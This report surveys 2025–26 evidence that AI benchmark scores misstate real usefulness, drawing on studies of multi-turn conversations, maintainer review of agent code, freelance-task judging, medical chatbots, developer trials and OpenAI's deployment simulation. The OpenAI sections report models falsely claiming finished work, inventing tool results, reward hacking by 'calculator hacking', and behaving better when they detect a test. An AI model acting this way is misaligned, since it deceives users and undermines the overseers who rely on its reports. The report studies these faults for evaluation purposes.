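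The tracker's data partly support the objection. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Part of this correlation comes from the Brier score, which rises with accuracy even if an agent gets no better at recognizing its own mistakes. An agent that always reports 90% confidence scores 0.59 if it succeeds half the time and 0.83 if it succeeds 80% of the time.

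Outcome consistency does not have this problem, and its correlation with accuracy across all 15 agents is only 0.43, partly because the weakest agents fail so consistently. Among the nine agents that succeed more than half the time, the correlation is 0.85. The sample is small, but among agents good enough to consider using, the more capable ones have generally been more consistent.

Anyone choosing an agent now still needs the separate measurements, even if the objection is a reasonable forecast of where agents are heading. The three most accurate agents all succeed on 79% to 80% of tasks, but paraphrases still reduce their accuracy by 10% to 15%. Their discrimination scores, which measure how well they flag their own mistakes, range from 0.54, close to guessing, to 0.66. Someone who knew only their accuracy could not tell which agent would do this best.

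### Instructions revealed over several turns

A paraphrase still gives an agent the whole task at once, but people often start with a vague request and add details as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when models receive the same information in pieces.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" uses 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks, each split into "shards" that contain one piece of information. In one example, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. The answer is five hours, because he gains only 12 an hour. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready, and later messages add the facts. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will say three hours.

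Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one shard per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the simulated user had no shards left to reveal, so the tested model could make several attempts. The researchers also gave each model the original instruction in one message and, as a control, all the shards in one message as a list. They ran ten conversations per instruction in each setting with each of 15 models, more than 200,000 conversations in total.

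Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces. The table shows scores for four of the strongest models on the four tasks with right or wrong answers. Each cell gives the score for the complete instruction, then the score for the gradual version.

| Model | Writing code | Database queries | Calling software tools | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97 → 73 | 93 → 46 | 95 → 63 | 92 → 71 |
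| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 → 68 | 97 → 44 | 98 → 36 | 90 → 64 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78 → 66 | 94 → 35 | 95 → 33 | 85 → 70 |
| o3 | 86 → 53 | 92 → 35 | 90 → 60 | 82 → 63 |

The other two tasks were writing captions for tables and summarising documents. Across all six tasks, models lost an average of 39% of their original score. Laban and colleagues also describe the result as a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a loss of 28%. The 39% figure averages the percentage losses for each model and task, so tasks with low scores count as much as those with high ones.

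When models received all the shards in one list, they kept 95% of their original performance. The rewording had therefore lost little information, and most of the performance loss came from spreading that information over several turns. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, even splitting an instruction into two parts caused the problem.

Models often gave a full answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then stuck too closely to it when given new facts. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The two models trained to reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their replies were 33% longer on average.

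Laban and colleagues attribute most of the loss to unreliability rather than lower ability. For each instruction, they defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores over ten conversations, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled to about 50 points. But on tasks with right or wrong answers, a model that succeeds in two of ten conversations gets the maximum aptitude score. Aptitude is therefore closer to pass@k than to the success rate, and it can stay almost unchanged when the success rate falls sharply.

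### Reminders, fresh starts and a task that did not suffer

Repeating earlier information recovered only part of the lost accuracy. On the four tasks in the table, GPT-4o scored 93% with complete instructions and 59% when the instructions came gradually. When the user repeated all the earlier facts in every message, it scored 65%. A single reminder of everything at the end brought the score to 77%, but a real system has no way to identify the last message in advance. Setting the temperature to 0 for both the model and the simulated user still left an unreliability of about 30 points.

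A user whose conversation has gone wrong can ask the model to list everything they have told it, then paste that list into a new conversation. Laban and colleagues recommend this, and models did well when given the shards in one list, which suggests that it should work. However, the user has to notice the problem first.

Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a ten-sentence German document about as well when given two sentences at a time as when given the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences added to the translation without changing the earlier part. The problem therefore seems to arise when a new fact, such as the melting snowballs, can change the whole answer.

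### Evidence from 2026

Researchers disagree about whether the simulated conversations understate or overstate the problem in real ones. Laban and colleagues think they probably understate it, since the simulated users never changed the subject or gave up, and always supplied the necessary facts in the end. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points to a bias in the other direction, because the simulated users were passive and did not correct a model's mistaken assumptions, which a real person might do. The paper attributes the loss in performance to a mismatch between what users mean and what models infer, and reports that rewriting the user's input before the model answered recovered much of it.

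The two explanations are compatible, since a model that guesses too early is misjudging what the user wants. But they suggest different remedies. Laban and colleagues want developers to train models to handle instructions given gradually without outside help, while the success of rewriting suggests that a scaffold could help models handle them.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026) applies the gradual method to systems that look up documents before answering. The assistants often asked for clarification when information was missing, doing so in 41% of their turns and trying to answer in 44%. The results include GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, so they do not establish how the newest models behave.

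No published study appears to have repeated the original experiment on the best models of late 2026, but customer-service tests suggest that the problem is now smaller, at least in that kind of work. Customers in τ-bench also say what they want over several turns, and GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% of the airline tasks. A model that lost 39% of its performance could score at most 61%, even if it would have scored 100% with complete instructions. However, an airline agent can look up many of the missing facts in the customer's booking, which the models in the 2025 experiment could not do.

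## Test scores checked by expert reviewers and ordinary users

Most benchmarks use a program to grade work, and the program can check only what its designers specified. People who would have to use the work usually accept less of it than the program did when they examine it themselves. Some benchmarks also contain faulty tasks that fail correct work, which makes tools look worse than they are.

### Code that passes its tests

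In March 2026, METR published a study of whether software maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, would accept changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Four maintainers took part, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by AI agents, and the study covered 95 of the benchmark's issues. The agents used five models, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 2024 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

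The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR did not tell them which ones a person had written. It asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. METR counted changes that failed the automatic tests as rejected. To check this assumption, it showed the maintainers a few of these changes, covering 27 issues, and they found that the tests had failed valid work on only one issue.

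Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so some rejections are weak evidence of bad code. To measure this disagreement, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged into their code. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. The automatic scores needed no adjustment because all the human changes passed the tests.

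After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic ones, compared with 34.9 points without it. Together, these two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, while the adjusted averages imply slightly over 40%. Scores on this benchmark vary by only a few points from run to run.

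The adjustment rests on only 47 human-written changes, and METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty this adds. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. Even when METR lowered the standard and counted every change that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the agents' scores were only about half of their automatic scores.

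Maintainers rejected code that had passed the tests for three main reasons: it was badly written or ignored the project's standards, it broke other parts of the program, or it did not fix the reported problem. The last two are more serious because a user who trusted the tests would have installed faulty software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

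The automatic scores also rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, but this finding is weak. It comes from lines fitted to five models, and with a standard error of 5.5 points, it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster.

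METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked on old versions of the projects without their usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the size of the gap for late-2026 models is unknown.

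METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes according to the automatic tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argued that progress closes such gaps quickly because AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, a sixfold difference means that models would satisfy maintainers on tasks of a given length about 8 to 16 months after passing the tests, though a company buying a tool today still gets its current acceptance rate.

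### Freelance projects judged as a client would judge them

The Remote Labor Index relies on people to judge work that is hard to test automatically. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web applications. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $633.

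An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three trained evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Evaluators judged 45.6% of the failed projects to be of poor quality and 35.7% to be incomplete, with some failing in both ways. Some videos stopped early, and one house's design changed between pictures. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe (2026) notes in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that on 9 November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and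 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

The best score has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year. Some of the increase up to July came from better test conditions. The spending limit rose from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticised each piece of work so the first could improve it. Those conditions are closer to how a company would seriously use an agent. But even at the best score of 41.3%, a client who relied on the agent alone would have to reject about three projects in five.

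The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge that opened and inspected the files. It set the judge's threshold so that the judge accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as the human evaluators had. The judge then greatly overrated two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
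| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, which a professional would produce from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built only a crude 3D model, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge has to open and examine the 3D file to notice the substitution, and current agents are often bad at operating 3D software. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so an automatic judge can be useful for comparing models even when it badly overstates how much of their work a client would accept.

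A high score on the index would not mean that an agent could do a freelancer's whole job, because the projects exclude work that needs direct contact with a client. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas people at work often have to find out what is wanted.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested agents on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Agents had to gather the context themselves, and Epoch held them to the standard it expects of employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available marks. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of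 six models met the employee standard. Agents can now do much of this kind of work, but someone still has to finish it. Epoch set and marked the tasks itself, but the results include the two strongest public models of late 2026.

### Medical answers that did not reach the user

An expert reviewer can spot a bad result and send it back, but members of the public often use a chatbot because they lack that expertise. They also decide what to tell the chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised study to test how much of a model's medical knowledge reaches these users.

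The researchers, mostly at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten invented medical scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema. They had to name possible conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

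The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3% when given the full scenarios directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using models named a relevant condition, that ratio would put the control group at about 47%.

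Much of the information was lost before the model gave its advice. The table shows how often each model named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario and how often it did so at any point in a conversation with a participant.

| Model | With the whole scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

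Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important details, and only 7 of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One reply correctly advised emergency care, while the other told the user to lie down in a dark room.

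Participants also often left the relevant condition out of their final answer after the models had suggested it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the relevant suggestions.

Ordinary tests did not predict these problems. The researchers compared each model's score on related medical exam questions with its users' results in the same scenario. In several cases the model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and their scores did not show which scenarios people would find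 difficult. Many of the customer-service and conversation benchmarks described earlier also rely on simulated users, so their scores may not predict results with real customers.

The study has limits as a guide to using chatbots now. Its participants were not ill, and people with frightening symptoms may try harder or think less clearly. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, with models that are now far behind the best. Newer models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues were unsure whether higher scores on medical tests would lead to better results with real users. A patient using a chatbot alone is also in a different position from clinic staff trained to use one.

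### How fast developers think they are

Experienced users can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each of the 246 tasks the developers listed. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39% longer), yet the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). Outside economists had predicted that tasks would take 39% less time, and machine-learning experts 38% less, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

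At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so a slowdown had seemed unlikely. METR suggests that its later study with maintainers makes the slowdown a little less surprising. If much of the code that passes its tests is not good enough to merge, developers must spend time correcting it.

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but neither estimate was a slowdown like the one in the first trial.

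METR considers these figures unreliable estimates of the real effect, and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the most enthusiastic users did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction. Some participants worked on other things while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

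Surveys avoid this problem, but they again rely on people's estimates of their own productivity. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that people using AI at work reported a median threefold increase in speed and a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong developers' estimates had been in 2025. The trial probably understates the benefit of current tools and the survey probably overstates it, so the true benefit probably lies somewhere in the very wide range between them.

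### Benchmarks that fail correct work

Errors in a benchmark can also make a tool seem less capable than it is, as they did when Claude Opus 4.5 first attempted CORE-Bench. The known faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks could lower scores considerably.

If all 24 faulty tasks had wrong answer keys that no correct agent could match, a perfect agent would score 52%. GPT-5.5, which succeeded on 79.5% of the 26 sound tasks, would score about 41% on the full set. This is the worst case, since an agent may still pass a faulty task, but it shows why a low score on the original benchmark is weak evidence that an agent can't do the work.

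OpenAI found faults on a similar scale in coding benchmarks. It had stopped trusting SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark had design problems and models had probably seen some of the material in training. It recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which it then audited in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation.

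In the audit, an automatic filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

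OpenAI describes four kinds of fault, which do not all affect scores in the same direction:

- Overly strict tests demand details that the instructions never mention, so they reject code that works.
- Incomplete instructions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce.
- Misleading instructions point the model towards behaviour that the tests reject.
- Weak tests check too little of the requested feature, so unfinished work can pass.

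The first three faults lower scores and account for most of the broken tasks. The engineers chose weak tests, which raise scores, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

Models sometimes pass broken tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests can explain some of these passes, but both reviews found too few weak tests to explain them all. Models may also have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code or seen the original solutions in training. A score of 80.3% could therefore understate a model's ability to write working code and still include some passes that it did not earn.

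### Which way each error runs

| Measurement | What the check found | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified tests, models of 2024–25 | Maintainers' adjusted scores were 24 points lower | Too high for code ready to merge |
| AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, 2026 | It accepted 2.3 to 2.9 times as much work as people did | Too high |
| Medical scenarios given directly to models of 2024 | People using the models named far fewer relevant conditions | Too high for public use |
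| Developers' beliefs about their speed, early 2025 | They felt 20% faster but took 19% longer | Too high |
| METR's second developer trial, late 2025 | Keen users and suitable tasks were missing | Probably too low |
| τ-bench's original airline tasks | 24 of 50 were faulty | Probably too low |
| SWE-Bench Pro | About 30% of tasks were broken | Mostly too low, with some unearned passes |

These errors can affect the same score, and they don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose an agent passes 60% of a benchmark in which a fifth of the tasks are impossible. It has passed 75% of the possible tasks, but if a company's reviewers would reject four in ten of those passes, it produces usable work on 45% of the possible tasks. Researchers can find the impossible tasks once and publish a corrected benchmark for everyone. The rejection rate depends on each company's standards, so its staff have to measure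 it by reviewing a sample of the agent's work.

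## What labs learn from real conversations and their own agents

A company that runs a language model product can measure failures on real requests because it keeps records of them. OpenAI published two kinds of measurement from these records in 2026. It forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave by giving them conversations that users had started with older models, and it estimated how often coding agents completed the work its own researchers gave them.

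### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls its forecasting method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the reply the user received.
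2. Have the candidate model write a new reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of fault that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new faults to the list, then freeze the grader's instructions for each one. The share of replies that the grader marks as faulty is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

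If the grader's instructions changed between the forecast and the check, nobody could tell a better model from a more lenient grader. The method simulates only one reply per conversation, because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, served as the grader and looked for 20 kinds of fault. Eleven concern harmful content, such as help with violent crime. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing the results of a tool. For these, the grader also read the model's written reasoning. A "fabricated fact" counts only if the reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue, so the rates exclude ordinary mistakes and do not measure how often ChatGPT is wrong.

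The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI included only users who let it use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details. It left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files and those of its own employees. It also left out all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and the API through which other companies build on its models, so most business use is missing.

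### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the model's release in March 2026. It then improved the simulation and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The table gives the rates of five of the faults per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
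|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| False claims of finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| False statements about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

About one reply in 390 contained a false claim that work was finished. At that rate, a product that sends ten million replies a day would send about 26,000 with such a claim.

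OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across the three releases was off by a factor of 1.5. If a fault's true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

Before a release, a developer mainly needs to know whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covers nine kinds of harmful content in three releases, or 27 cases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

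The two methods gave different results in five of those cases, and the simulation was right each time. Three of the five concerned extremist content. No model had given an unsafe answer to the hard prompts on that subject, so those prompts could not show a change in either direction. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and nine of them come from the retrospective forecasts.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same as it was for GPT-5.2. It came closer on 11 of the 20 faults, but a statistical test across all 20 found no advantage (p = 0.66, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about two times in three). Many rates hardly moved between the two models, which made the no-change forecast hard to beat. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but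 for only 3 of the other 9.

A developer can't know before release which rates will change. But a forecast of no change can never reveal a problem, whereas the simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple.

### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast concerned a fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. A user who asks for 17% of £2,340 may get the right answer but wrongly believe the model looked something up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in training without doing what the trainers wanted.

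Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release, their automated audit found the fault, so OpenAI could have used the method to find it before release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Finding one fairly common fault is little evidence that the audit would catch others.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. It rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

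Such an error could occur because people ask a new model different things or because the simulated product doesn't behave like the real one. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real users again inside the simulation. The model and the messages were the same as in real use, so any large difference in the results had to come from the simulation. Differences between the simulated and real product accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

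The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind the live product, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem because their results depend on things outside the conversation. For example, if a shop replays last month's refund requests to test a new model, the order database will show that the shop has already paid the refunds, so the new model will see different information than the old one did. If its tools can issue real refunds, it might also pay some customers twice.

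### Imitating the tools

OpenAI addresses this by having another language model imitate the tools. The company tested this on about 120,000 runs in which its employees had used a coding agent based on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 took over at the last turn, and whenever it called a tool, the imitating model supplied a plausible result. The imitating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only network services.

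A third model then saw the real and simulated versions of each run and tried to pick the real one. The simulated version fooled it 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its runs with simulated tools, its fault rates were also close to those in the real runs.

These results are promising for agents, which depend on tools far more than ordinary chat does. But the sample included only runs for which OpenAI had a complete copy of the code. A company that did not save the state of its database at the time of each request would give an imitator much less to work with.

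Replayed conversations also look less like tests than conventional evaluations do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% in each group of conventional tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer.

### Faults too rare to appear

OpenAI says the method can't measure faults that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. Even at exactly that rate, a random sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no examples of the fault.

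The limit for discovering an unknown fault is higher. The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misalignment. Williams and colleagues conclude that none occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming that the audit never misses a fault that appears at least ten times. For rarer failures, developers still need deliberate attacks, targeted tests or statistical extrapolation from the riskiest requests they have seen.

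### A version that outsiders can run

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to share their chats in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the new replies' fault rates with those in real ChatGPT use.

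Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on recent ChatGPT conversations, but still useful. Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with the ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared with WildChat at close to the real rate.

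Old chats are a poor guide to how agents behave. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Six of the faults, including false claims of finished work, are closely tied to tool use or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll found that the raw errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other faults. That seems inconsistent with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment faults, which include the six, so they probably calculated the two figures differently. Both figures show that the public data worked less well for this kind of fault.

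Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment faults only from 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for one fault, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial test conversations, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

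A business can use its own records instead of a public collection such as WildChat. Forecasts were better when the old conversations resembled the new ones, so a shop would probably learn more from a few thousand of its own refund requests than from a much larger public collection. It would have to write graders for the failures it cares about, such as a skipped identity check, and have staff verify a sample of the graders' decisions.

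### How often OpenAI's researchers get finished work from agents

Deployment Simulation counts particular faults. To find out how often agents complete real work, OpenAI examined the tasks its research staff give to coding agents, as described in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). It used an AI classifier to judge, from evidence of what happened in each task, whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and grouped the rest by how long it estimated a person would need.

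Leaving out uncertain cases can change the result considerably. Suppose an agent succeeds on 46 of 100 tasks with known outcomes, and the outcomes of another 50 tasks are unknown. Its success rate on all 150 could be anywhere from 31% to 64%.

OpenAI updated its method for a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), released on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

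Success fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate would imply. If the chance of failure were the same at every point in a task, an agent that completes 46% of tasks of one length should complete about 21% of tasks twice as long. The observed figure was 35%, and the March figures show the same pattern. This does not prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work, because researchers may hand over a long task only when it looks suitable.

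The rates are low compared with benchmark results. METR's June estimate of an 11.3-hour horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggests the model would complete well over half of two-to-four-hour tasks. When OpenAI's researchers used models for tasks of that length in October, the models, probably newer ones, completed slightly under half without help. The comparison is rough because METR's estimate is uncertain and the two organisations measured human time differently. Part of the gap may exist because METR's tasks have clear goals and a program to score them, which a researcher's request may lack.

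Success rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. EconoTimes reports that from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. With the same agent, a team's overall success rate would be 52% if its requests were split evenly between these two kinds of task, and 68% if four-fifths were monitoring tasks.

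A change of this sort could explain some of the improvement since March, and OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. A change in tasks could also have hidden some of the improvement. The September report found that researchers were giving agents higher-level and longer tasks, which may have been harder even within the same time band.

### What an outside buyer can take from these figures

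OpenAI's figures come from work that people needed done, so they avoid the main weakness of a demonstration. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report involved at least one human intervention, though some of those interventions may not have been necessary. This suggests that even in a leading laboratory in late 2026, a person should expect to step in on many tasks that would take half a working day.

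A buyer should not expect the same percentages. OpenAI's researchers are experts who use agents all day, know which requests tend to work and can recognise a bad result. They may have models that the public can't use, and they can ask the people who built the agent for help. These advantages would tend to make an outsider's success rate lower. But AI research is difficult, and a company that wants an agent to update spreadsheets may do better than the researchers did.

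The difference between 79% and 25% is probably more useful to a buyer than the averages, because it shows how poorly success at one job predicts success at another, even with the same users. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, a buyer pays for about 1.3 attempts per successful monitoring task and four per successful piece of serving code, not counting the time staff spend finding failures.

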